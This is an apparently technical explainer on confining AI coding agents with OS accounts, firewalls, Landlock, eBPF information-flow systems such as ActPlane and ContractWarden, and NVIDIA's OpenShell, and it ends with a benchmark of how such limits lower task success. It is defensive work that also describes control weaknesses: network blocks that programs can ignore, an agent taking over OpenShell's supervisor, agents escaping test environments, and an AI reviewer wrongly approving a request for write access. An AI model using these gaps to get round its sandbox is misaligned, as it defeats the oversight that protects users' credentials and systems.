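The program rule fails on the build script because the script runs in Python, which the rule doesn't cover. Ana could add a rule for Python, but then her own Python scripts couldn't read her keys either. SELinux and AppArmor can avoid this by applying a program's restrictions to the programs it starts, which makes them partly per-process mechanisms.

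The effect of rules for a process tree depends on where the tree starts. If the agent is part of the editor, as in Cursor, confining the whole tree would confine the editor too, so the harness has to apply the rules to each command instead.

A separate account for the agent would also fix the "By account" column, because the build script would inherit that account and have no access to Ana's keys.

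### What OpenAI rejected for Codex on Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025. Developers had to approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing Windows features didn't solve the problem:

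- AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps that know in advance what they need to access. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model chooses.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It isolates programs well, but Codex has to work with the developer's real files and tools. Windows Home doesn't include it either.
- Mandatory Integrity Control gives processes and files a trust level, and a process can't write to anything above its own level. Codex could run at the low level, with only the workspace relabelled to match. But every other low-level program on the computer could then write to the workspace too.

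### A second identity for each command

OpenAI's first working version confined Codex without administrator rights. It used two features of Windows permissions.

Windows files have access control lists (ACLs), which record who may access the file and in what ways. Each entry refers to a user or group by a security identifier, or SID. Software can also create a synthetic SID, which can appear in an ACL but doesn't belong to any real user.

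On Windows, each process has a token that holds its identity and privileges. If the token is write-restricted, Windows makes a second check whenever the process tries to write. Both the user and at least one security identifier (SID) on a special list in the token must have permission.

The first version combined them like this:

1. The setup step creates a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write`.
2. It gives this SID permission to write, execute and delete in the current directory and any other directories the user has configured.
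3. It denies the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the workspace.
4. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token. The token's list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in Windows group.

If the agent edits a file in Ana's project on Windows, both checks pass because her account and `sandbox-write` can both write there. If the agent tries to change a file in her Documents folder, the check on her account passes but the check on `sandbox-write` fails. Her editor has an ordinary token, so it can still change that file. Child processes inherit the limits, so this is a per-process policy, even though it uses the user account system.

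The second check doesn't apply to reading, so the agent could still read any file that Ana could, including her keys. The entry for Everyone also leaves a gap, because any folder that Everyone may write to passes the second check. According to *Windows*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex on that system, Codex warns users when it finds such folders.

ACLs are also slow to change in a large workspace, whereas on a Mac, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. ACL entries stay on a folder after the task ends, so Codex would need a different SID for each project to keep projects separate.

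### Why the firewall couldn't target the commands

Blocking the network was harder. Adding Windows Firewall rules generally requires administrator rights, so the first version relied on environment variables. They sent web traffic to a proxy address that didn't work and made Git's SSH connections fail. Codex also put fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts ahead of the real programs in the search path.

This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables or open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and writes that it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code. Harmless programs with their own networking code could bypass it too.

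OpenAI then considered requiring administrator rights so that it could use the firewall. But none of the firewall's ways of selecting traffic matched the commands that Codex starts:

- Windows can't match a firewall rule to a synthetic SID on a token's restricted list.
- A rule for `codex.exe` doesn't cover the Git and Python processes it starts. A rule for `python.exe` covers every Python program on the computer.
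- A rule for the user's account applies to everything the developer runs, including her browser.
- A rule for a port or address restricts a kind of connection, while OpenAI wanted to block all outgoing connections from one process tree.

The firewall could select traffic by account or by program, but not by process tree, which OpenAI needed. OpenAI therefore ran the process tree under a different account.

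### One account offline, one online

The current version creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from the offline account but don't restrict the online account. Commands still get a write-restricted token, so the account determines their network access and the token limits where they can write.

A separate setup program asks for administrator approval. It creates the accounts and firewall rules, then encrypts the accounts' credentials and stores them where the sandbox users can't read them. After that, `codex.exe` can run without administrator rights.

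Each command starts in three steps:

1. `codex.exe`, running as Ana, starts a helper program under one of the sandbox accounts.
2. The helper creates a write-restricted token from its own token.
3. It starts the command with the restricted token.

The helper is necessary because Windows wouldn't reliably let a process running as Ana start a command with another user's restricted token.

The new accounts could have protected Ana's keys, because Windows users can't read each other's profile folders by default and `.ssh` is inside hers. But OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the developer can, and many commands would fail without that access. So the setup program gives the sandbox accounts permission to read her profile folder, along with `C:\Windows` and the main program folders. Her keys may have stricter permissions of their own, but the separate account no longer guarantees that they are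 protected.

The accounts don't enforce her registry rule either, because one has no network access and the other has no firewall restrictions. She still needs an egress proxy.

Policies on company laptops may forbid new users or firewall changes, or stop the new accounts from logging on. Codex may then fall back to the older sandbox, which relies on environment variables to block the network. OpenAI describes it as weaker but still useful. Ana should check which sandbox she is running, especially if she expects the firewall to protect her keys.

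### An agent account on Linux

On her Linux laptop, Ana can create an account for the agent and share the project through a group:

```
sudo useradd --create-home agent         # the agent's account
sudo groupadd project                    # a group for both of them
sudo usermod -aG project ana
sudo usermod -aG project agent

sudo mv /home/ana/project /srv/project   # out of Ana's home directory
sudo chgrp -R project /srv/project
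sudo chmod -R g+rwX /srv/project         # the group may edit it
sudo find /srv/project -type d \
    -exec chmod g+s {} +                 # new files get the same group
chmod 600 /srv/project/.env              # only Ana may read the password

sudo -u agent -i                         # open a shell as the agent
```

She moves the project because the agent needs search permission on every directory in the project's path. If she gave the agent access to her home directory instead, it could read any file there with loose permissions, perhaps including the one with her cloud password.

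The agent can now edit the project but can't read Ana's `~/.ssh`, which only she may open, connect to her `ssh-agent` or stop her editor. It can no longer use her passwordless `sudo`, because that right belongs to her account. `sudo` also normally clears most environment variables, so a password stored in one of Ana's variables usually doesn't reach the agent's shell.

A permission bit can keep the agent from reading `.env`, but the agent can still delete or replace the file because it has write access to its directory. Tests that need the password in `.env` will fail when the agent runs them.

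The agent owns the files it creates, and on some systems the default permissions let the group read them but not write to them, so Ana can't edit the agent's new code until she changes the default. Git won't let the agent work in a repository that another user owns unless the agent's account lists it as safe. If Ana installed Node.js in her home directory, the agent needs its own copy.

To enforce the registry rule, Ana can use the Linux firewall, which can select connections by the account that opened them, much as OpenAI's rules do on Windows. She can block all connections from the agent's account except those to an egress proxy on her laptop. The account, firewall and proxy together can then enforce all three of her rules without SELinux, Landlock or a seccomp filter.

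But if the harness also runs under the agent's account, the commands it starts share its credentials and network access, as they did in a shared SELinux domain. Ana could separate the two by running the harness under her own account and having it start commands as `agent`, but not every harness supports this.

### The same account on a Mac

macOS uses the same kind of permission bits, so a standard account for the agent protects `~/.ssh` there too. But ordinary Mac accounts share a group named `staff`. If that group can read a file in Ana's home directory, the agent may be able to read it as well, so she has to check more than her keys.

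Developer tools may need extra setup. Homebrew, a package manager, normally makes the account that installed it the owner of its directory, so the agent can run tools from there but can't install new ones without further permission. The agent also doesn't have access to the passwords in Ana's login keychain, which is good for security but will break commands that need them.

### One developer's change of mind

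The security blogger Patrick McCanna recommended a dedicated user account for Claude Code, then replaced it with bubblewrap a week later. He explains in *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access* that adjusting permissions to protect `.env` files was tedious and that the account didn't restrict network access.

His first objection applies to many projects, especially if secrets and source code share directories. But his bubblewrap command covers each `.env` file with an empty device, so it also needs the exact path of each one. The agent can read any new secret stored under another name.

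The network objection applies equally to his replacement, because the command includes `--share-net`, which gives the agent access to the computer's network. Either approach needs a firewall or a proxy to restrict network access. The command is clearly better at protecting files outside the project, because it exposes only the parts of his home directory that he lists.

McCanna also wants protection that doesn't depend on the agent's developer implementing its sandbox correctly. A separate account provides this, as long as Ana creates it herself and starts the whole agent under it.

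### Simple accounts or flexible sandboxes

Accounts are easy to inspect. The operating system records who owns each process and file, so Ana doesn't have to rely on a log from the harness. She can list the agent's processes with `ps -u agent` and find files it created with `find /srv/project -user agent`. The second command won't find other users' files that the agent edited in place, because editing a file that way doesn't change its owner.

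The account's limits also apply to any background process the agent leaves running after a command ends, and Ana can find that process by its owner.

A process sandbox is easier to change than a set of user accounts, because the harness can give each command its own rules. With accounts, turning the network on and off takes two accounts, one with network access and one without, as in Codex on Windows. If Ana also wanted to keep ten projects apart, she would need 20 accounts, plus groups and firewall rules for them.

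Landlock and Seatbelt need no administrator rights and don't change who owns the files, so they are a better default for a product that has to work as soon as a developer installs it. A separate user account makes more sense for an agent that runs every day with the same access, and Ana can still run a process sandbox under that account to tighten the rules for individual commands.

### Agent accounts in Windows

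Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced separate standard accounts for agents that act on a user's behalf. Copilot Actions, a feature that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's apps, was the first to use them. Android already runs every app under a separate account, but ordinary desktop programs on Windows normally run under the user's own account.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent got its own account and worked in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the user could keep working. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

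An agent could request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In early preview builds, turning on the feature granted access to all six. Later builds prompted users for consent and let them choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

This protects Ana's keys better than Codex's accounts do, because `.ssh` isn't one of the six folders. But she can only share all six together, so if her project is in Documents, she also has to share her other documents and her pictures. Agent accounts can also use any folder open to all authenticated users and any app installed for everyone.

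Windows can also run MCP servers under an agent account, which addresses a gap in products that sandbox only shell commands. These servers can't read the user's files or credentials without permission, but they can use the internet. According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation, users grant file access to the host app, which uses the servers, and not to each server. If Ana lets her agent's file organiser read her documents, a weather server used by the same app can read them too.

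### Microsoft's choice of containers

Microsoft now offers developers both approaches through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which turns one set of rules into whatever controls the operating system supports. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends process isolation for coding agents, which need commands to start quickly. It recommends session isolation, with a separate account, for agents that run for a long time or need a desktop. Windows attributes everything in such a session to the agent's account, so an administrator can tell the agent's actions from the user's.

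On Windows, MXC's process containers use mechanisms based on AppContainer, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. OpenAI had rejected AppContainer as too narrow for Codex, but Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that Codex is among the products that support MXC. MXC also has a learning mode that logs each refusal so developers can see what a tool needs. Writing rules from those logs carries the same risks as using `audit2allow`.

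Microsoft warned when it published the preview code in June 2026 that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat an MXC profile as a security boundary. On Windows, the preview couldn't deny particular paths or filter network traffic by host, so it couldn't express Ana's registry rule directly. Microsoft released MXC for general use on 7 October. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), Microsoft postponed the controls that use its company-wide identity service to separate an agent's activity from an employee's.

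## ActPlane, ContractWarden and OpenShell: rules that change with the task

Suppose Ana's tests need the database password in `~/project/.env`, but she doesn't want the password to leave her laptop. She needs a rule that stops a process from sending data out once it has read `.env`. She can't write this rule as a fixed list of files and hosts. With such a list, she can block access to the file, which breaks the tests, block the network, which breaks `npm install`, or allow both, which leaves the password exposed.

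Sandlock can withdraw network access when the agent starts the test runner, but Ana would have to know in advance which commands read the file. Two research systems from 2026, ActPlane and ContractWarden, record in the kernel what each process has read and base their decisions on that record. NVIDIA's OpenShell keeps no such record, but its network rules can change during a task.

### eBPF: kernel programs that keep state

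Extended BPF (eBPF) is the successor to the instruction set that seccomp filters use. It lets an administrator load more capable programs into a running kernel and attach them to hooks. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that what an eBPF program can do depends on where it is attached. A program on an LSM hook runs before the operation and can refuse it, but one at a tracepoint, a marker elsewhere in the kernel, runs after the event, too late to refuse it.

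eBPF programs can store data in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several programs can share. A seccomp filter has no such storage, so it judges every system call in isolation. Galletta's example is an attacker who reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 on another machine and then starts a program. Each step is ordinary by itself. His system, BPFence, generates three eBPF programs that share a map:

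1. The first records that the process has read a key.
2. The second records a connection to port 22, but only if the process has already read a key.
3. The third kills the process if it tries to start a program after both.

BPFence keeps this record separately for each process, and Galletta assumes that attackers won't split the steps between processes to get around it. But agents routinely split their work between processes without meaning any harm. For example, the shell starts `cat`, `cat` passes text to a script, and the script opens a connection. Ana's rule can only work if the record follows the data from process to process.

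### ActPlane: from project instructions to kernel rules

Many developers write rules for their agents in text files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these files in 64 popular projects and found 1,361 rules, such as an instruction to run the tests before committing. A model may forget a rule or follow a prompt injection instead. ActPlane lets the kernel enforce some of these rules.

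Here are two rules for Ana in ActPlane's language:

```
source AGENT  = exec "claude"
source SECRET = file "/home/ana/project/.env"

rule keep-password-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "This process has used the database password."

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0
    since write "/home/ana/project/src/**"
  because "Run make test, then commit."
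```

Each `source` line defines a label. The first rule blocks new connections from any process labeled `SECRET`. The second blocks a commit unless `make test` has succeeded since the source code last changed.

`block` refuses an operation before it happens, while `kill` ends the process afterwards. A third action, `notify`, only sends the agent a message.

A rule reaches the kernel and takes effect like this:

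1. A language model reads the project's instructions and code and writes the rule.
2. A compiler turns it into an entry in a compact table. The explanation after `because` stays outside the kernel.
3. A privileged program loads the table and the eBPF programs before the agent starts.
4. When a process opens a file, starts a program or connects to a server, the eBPF programs update the labels and check the rules.
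5. If a rule matches, they carry out its action and report its number. Software outside the kernel looks up the explanation, and the harness passes it to the model.

The agent can add its own rules during the task, but it can't weaken the ones it started with. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for rules loaded before the agent starts. An agent's own rules can keep it from making mistakes, but a hijacked agent could decline to write any.

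### How labels spread

A process that reads a labelled file gets the file's label, and a file gets the labels of any process that writes to it. Child processes inherit their parent's labels. This technique is called information-flow control.

Suppose one script reads `.env`, encodes the password and saves it in `/tmp/out`, and another script tries to upload that file. `/tmp/out` has the label `SECRET`, and the second script gets the same label when it reads the file, so the kernel refuses the connection. Encoding the password doesn't prevent this because ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents.

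For the same reason, ActPlane treats a harmless test log as if it contained the password. Labels also accumulate, so after a long session much of the project may carry `SECRET`. Ana can clear a label that her own rules introduced, but the agent can't.

ActPlane targets 45% of the 1,361 rules. The others concern the contents of files, such as a preferred coding style (38%), or how the agent reasons or communicates (17%). Some of ActPlane's rules are easy to sidestep. For example, a rule about `git` doesn't match a Git client that the agent has written itself, though ActPlane can still check that client's file writes and connections.

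### Telling the agent why

When SELinux or Landlock blocks an action, the agent sees only "Permission denied". To test how much an explanation helps, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules and had a model write five short work sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule and three broke it, either directly, through a script or through a file that looked harmless. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, continued each session under one of five systems. Three were baselines that check the agent's tool calls: a language model that judges each call, pattern matching, and FIDES, which tracks data flow between calls.

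| | Correct outcomes, of 190 sessions | Violations handled, of 114 | Wrong interventions, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The baselines missed nearly all violations hidden in harmless-looking files, because the forbidden action happened after the tool call had begun. Both versions of ActPlane detected about three quarters of all violations. With explanations, 97.7% of those detections led to a correct outcome, compared with 31.4% without them.

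The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. Another language model judged the sessions and was told to count a violation as handled if the agent learned about it and might try to comply, even if it never complied. A version that gives no explanations is bound to do badly on that measure.

The explanations also came with more wrong interventions. ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sessions, 17 of them because the model had written rules too broadly.

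### The safety test and the overhead

Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempt an agent into harmful actions such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those tasks (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

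The 28 remaining failures included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane had no hooks.

A model wrote the rules for each task from its description alone. In this benchmark, completing a task generally requires the harmful action, so the description often reveals what to forbid. It wouldn't reveal a prompt injection that arrives halfway through a task, so the 74% figure doesn't show how well ActPlane would handle one.

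With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule matched during these measurements, so they don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

### ContractWarden: a person sets the boundary

ActPlane depends on a model to turn vague instructions into rules. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, ask a person to make a few simple decisions instead. The user lists the files and directories that matter and gives each one of three settings:

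- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks access.
- `no_egress` lets a process use the file but then cuts that process off from the network.

A model may suggest the settings, but a person has to confirm each one. Ana could choose `deny` for `~/.ssh` and `no_egress` for `.env`. ContractWarden then starts the task's process but holds it at a gate until a privileged service has installed the settings and read them back to check them. After that, the process runs the agent's code. If any step fails, the process stays at the gate.

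The `no_egress` restriction spreads through files, pipes and Unix domain sockets. ContractWarden checks it when a process creates a network socket, when it connects and each time it sends data. The last check covers a process that opens a connection before reading `.env`. Ana's ActPlane rule would miss this case because it applies only to new connections.

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests, including this one, and ran each 30 times on ContractWarden, which passed all 570 runs. They also ran each test once on a fixed version of ActPlane, which passed nine, failed three and partly passed four. The remaining three covered features that ActPlane lacked or handled differently. They chose the tests to match ContractWarden's own goals, so the results are weak evidence about which system is better overall. ContractWarden has no equivalent of Ana's rule about testing before a commit.

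The cost varied with the machine:

| Slowdown on three file-reading workloads | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 12–13% | 33–61% |
| Physical machine | 36–62% | 137–179% |

These figures are much higher than those Zheng and colleagues reported for ActPlane because the workloads do little except open and read files, whereas a real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. The slowdown is larger on the physical machine because runs are shorter there, so the same extra work takes up a larger share of the time.

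ContractWarden protects only what the user lists. If Ana forgets to list the file with her cloud password, the agent can read it and send it anywhere.

The `no_egress` setting would also cause trouble in ordinary use. Her tests read the password to connect to a database, but ContractWarden checks a socket when the process creates it, before the process has named a destination. The check would therefore probably block even a network connection to a database on her own laptop. ActPlane's rules can make exceptions for particular destinations.

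The harness has a similar problem if it runs inside the task. It reads the test output through a pipe, so it picks up the restriction and can no longer contact the model provider. The rule blocks this contact because anything the harness sends to the model might include the password. But one test run could then end the session, and ContractWarden gives the task no way to lift the restriction.

### OpenShell: file rules in the kernel, network rules outside

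OpenShell runs the whole agent, including its harness, in a sandbox. In September 2026, NVIDIA introduced a larger safety platform that includes OpenShell, partly in response to reports of agents escaping test environments, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how its parts divide the work:

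- The broker is a small process without special privileges that starts the agent inside the sandbox. It limits the agent's file access with a Landlock ruleset. It also uses seccomp to intercept every socket call and forwards these calls to the supervisor.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, for example in a second container. It compares each request with the policy, opens the real connection and relays the data.
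- The gateway is the part that users deal with. It receives the policy and the credentials and starts a supervisor for each agent.

An outer barrier blocks every network route from the sandbox except the one to its supervisor. If the agent got past the broker's seccomp filter, it still couldn't contact another server directly.

Landlock can enforce the file rules by itself because the permitted paths are known when the sandbox starts. The network rules need the supervisor because they can depend on host names and the content of requests. NVIDIA says that, for some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. For example, Ana could let the agent download packages from the registry but not publish any.

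Whether Ana used SELinux or a separate user account, the agent's commands shared the harness's credentials. The supervisor also solves this problem. OpenShell keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks.

Earlier versions had a weaker separation, and a May 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor inside every sandbox. Even now, an agent that took over the supervisor could bypass the policy or change the logs. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore built a version that runs the supervisor in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine. This reduced network socket throughput by 51–70%.

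File rules stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, but users can change the network rules while the agent works. If the agent requests a host that isn't on the list, OpenShell blocks the request and prompts a person for approval, which, if granted, lasts for the life of the sandbox. None of the network conditions in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* depends on which files the agent has read, so OpenShell can't express Ana's rule about `.env`.

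That guide predates the platform's launch and describes two defaults that Ana should check. On a kernel without Landlock, the sandbox still started, but without file restrictions. Until the user switched to enforcement, OpenShell logged requests that broke a rule about reading and writing but did not block them.

### SELinux-style rules for tools

The kernel can record that a process read a file and opened a connection, but not that the agent was reading an email from a stranger. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to the agent's tools instead. SEAgent labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy the results are.

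SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases during each request, and its rules match paths in that graph. One rule stops the agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks high-risk actions that follow text from an untrusted outside source. If a text message tells the agent to uninstall an app, SEAgent can block the uninstall request because it came after the message, but the kernel may have no way to distinguish that request from any other.

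SEAgent reports that no attack succeeded in its tests on two collections of prompt injections, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. But it assumes that the tools are trustworthy and their labels are right, and it allows any action that no rule matches. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them.

The shell is the main difficulty for Ana's coding agent. SEAgent treats one shell command as one tool call, even if the command runs a script that reads `.env` and uploads it. ActPlane can follow the data inside that script, but it can't detect that the instruction to run the script came from a stranger. An agent that handles both email and code could use both kinds of rule.

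### Who writes the rules, and who loads them

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules that ActPlane targets for about 3 cents each. All of them compiled, but that only shows that they follow the grammar. In the test with 190 sessions, ActPlane missed violations when rules were too narrow and interfered with permitted work when they were too broad. After the model reviewed the sessions it had missed and revised its rules once, detection in the same test rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. The improvement might be smaller on new sessions.

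With ContractWarden, a person must decide on every listed file once, before the task begins. This should cause less fatigue than approving commands one by one. Cui and colleagues accept that people may still choose the wrong setting.

Before a proposed change becomes policy, an OpenShell program called the policy prover uses formal logic to test whether the change stays within limits the operator has set. NVIDIA tried to defeat the approval process in twelve sessions in which agents sought write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This was NVIDIA's own test with a single goal, but it shows why a model's approval shouldn't be the last step.

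ActPlane and ContractWarden also need administrator rights to load their eBPF programs, which makes them harder to ship in a product than Landlock or seccomp. Both depend on the agent never obtaining those rights, so Ana would have to start it with `no_new_privs` set or make `sudo` ask for her password again.

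## Boundary-Bench: how coding agents perform under enforced limits

A sandbox can stop an agent from doing work its user wants done. Boundary-Bench measures this effect by rerunning Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks with automatic tests, under limits that the operating system enforces. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models this way in *Permission Denied*. Under the strictest limits, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. The average success rate fell from 73.7% to 59.4%, and most of the drop came from removing root access, which the unrestricted agents had.

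### The tasks and the limits

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, such as building a database program or recovering lost work in a Git repository. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for 9,612 runs in all.

With no limits, the agent runs as root, can contact any server and can write anywhere. At the non-root level, it runs under an ordinary account without `sudo`. The strictest level adds restrictions on three axes:

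- **Network:** A firewall rule for the agent's account forces all traffic through an egress proxy. The proxy allows 205 domains, including GitHub and the main package registries for JavaScript and Python.
- **Filesystem:** The agent can write only to its workspace, temporary directories and a few directories that its harness needs. It can still read everything an ordinary user could.
- **Privilege:** The agent runs with `no_new_privs` set and can't gain any of root's capabilities.

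Ana could build a similar setup from a separate account, a firewall, a proxy and read-only mounts. But her `~/.ssh` rule restricts reading, which Boundary-Bench doesn't, and her network rule allows one registry, while Boundary-Bench allows 205 domains. The results therefore don't show how much her exact rules would reduce an agent's performance.

The agent discovers the limits only through ordinary errors, such as "Read-only file system" or HTTP 403 (Forbidden).

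### Success and cost at each level

Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. The other four models ran in the Terminus-2 harness. Cost is the average in US dollars for one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, no limits | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, no limits | Cost, non-root | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
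| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 | $50 | $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 | $29 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 | $14 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 | $136 | $138 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 | $147 | $164 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 | $318 | $375 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 | $213 | $290 |
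| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $32 | $37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 | $36 | $39 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 | $30 | $27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 | $35 | $26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $82 | $123 |
| Average | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | $83 | $94 | $110 |

Under the strictest limits, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%.

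Small gaps between models mean little here. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Three runs per task reduce that noise but don't remove it. The harness can also matter more than the limits. With no limits, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of tasks in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build.

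### Which limit costs most

Removing root access accounts for 12.3 of the 14.3 points of lost success. The remaining restrictions together account for only about two points, which Davidovich and colleagues don't attribute to any one axis because several limits change at once.

The order of the levels probably makes the filesystem limits look less disruptive than they are. An agent without root already can't install software in system directories, so making those directories read-only afterwards breaks little more. If the read-only rule had come first, many of the failures attributed to losing root would have been attributed to that rule instead.

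Network limits caused 90.5% of the 5,800 blocked actions in the 2,051 runs at the strictest level that had complete logs. Many of these were repeated refusals within the same run. Network limits blocked at least one action in 500 runs, compared with 283 for privilege limits and 158 for filesystem limits.

Ana's agent shouldn't have root anyway, so the most relevant comparison for her is between the non-root level and the strictest level. Average success fell from 61.4% at the non-root level to 59.4% at the strictest, though four of the 12 models scored slightly higher. The average bill rose by 18%.

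### One task, from refusal to outcome

The task `mcmc-sampling-stan` requires a statistics package for the programming language R. With no limits, agents passed it in 88.9% of runs. Under the strictest limits, a typical run went like this:

1. The agent tries to install the package from CRAN, R's main package archive. CRAN isn't one of the 205 permitted domains, so the proxy returns error 403.
2. The agent tries other copies of the archive, and the proxy refuses those too.
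3. It finds the same package in an operating-system archive that the proxy allows.
4. It can't write to the system directories, so it puts the package in its workspace and tells its own script where to look.
5. The script runs and produces the right estimates.
6. The test opens a new R session, which can't find the package, and the agent fails the task.

All 36 runs failed, although the estimates were right in 34 of them. The agents' work might have satisfied somebody who only wanted the estimates, but it didn't provide a working installation. Davidovich and colleagues got a passing result under the same limits by adding a small wrapper script that gives every R session the package's location.

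In another task, `sqlite-with-gcov`, every run failed because of a flaw in the test. Agents built the SQLite database program in their workspace, but the test checked only where root would find it. When the researchers made the test check the workspace as well, 80.6% of runs passed, compared with 97.2% without limits. They repaired five such tests, and two of the scores rose. The large table uses the original tests, so it slightly overstates how much the limits lower scores.

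### Retrying, rebuilding and giving up

Agents rarely gave up early. The next table covers the 82 tasks that are possible under the strictest limits, with the repaired tests:

| Outcome | No limits | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

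Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals. About 62% of all network refusals were for a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some of these repeats were probably automatic, because package installers retry failed downloads by default, but the logs don't distinguish automatic retries from the model's own decisions. Filesystem and privilege errors such as "Read-only file system" led to no repeats, perhaps because they look more final than a failed download.

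The most expensive response was to rebuild whatever the agent couldn't install. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna worked under the strictest limits on one of two tasks, building a compiler or training an image classifier. They attributed 97% of the change in cost to workarounds such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate held at 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task.

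The experiment measures what limits cost a cooperative agent and does not test whether they would hold against one trying to get past them.

### Tasks that assume root

Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible under the strictest limits. Six require the agent to write to a system directory, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh asks for a token count from a dataset on Hugging Face, which the proxy blocks. Thirteen runs still passed the seventh task by submitting the expected number. In the run the researchers describe, the agent never obtained the dataset, so the model may have memorised the answer.

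Without these seven tasks, and with the repaired tests, the average loss shrinks from 14.3 points to 7.4. The rest of the loss is concentrated too. Davidovich and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench's own reference solutions under the strictest limits and split the 82 tasks by the result:

- For 50 tasks, the reference solution still worked. Agents' success moved from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise.
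- For 32 tasks, it broke, and the researchers had to write a new one. Agents' success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

The two groups of tasks were about equally hard without limits, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Filesystem or privilege limits broke 26 of the 32 reference solutions, and network limits broke 17, including 11 that also broke under filesystem or privilege limits. The benchmark's tasks were developed on machines where every user is root and can download anything, and most of the measured loss comes from assuming that access.

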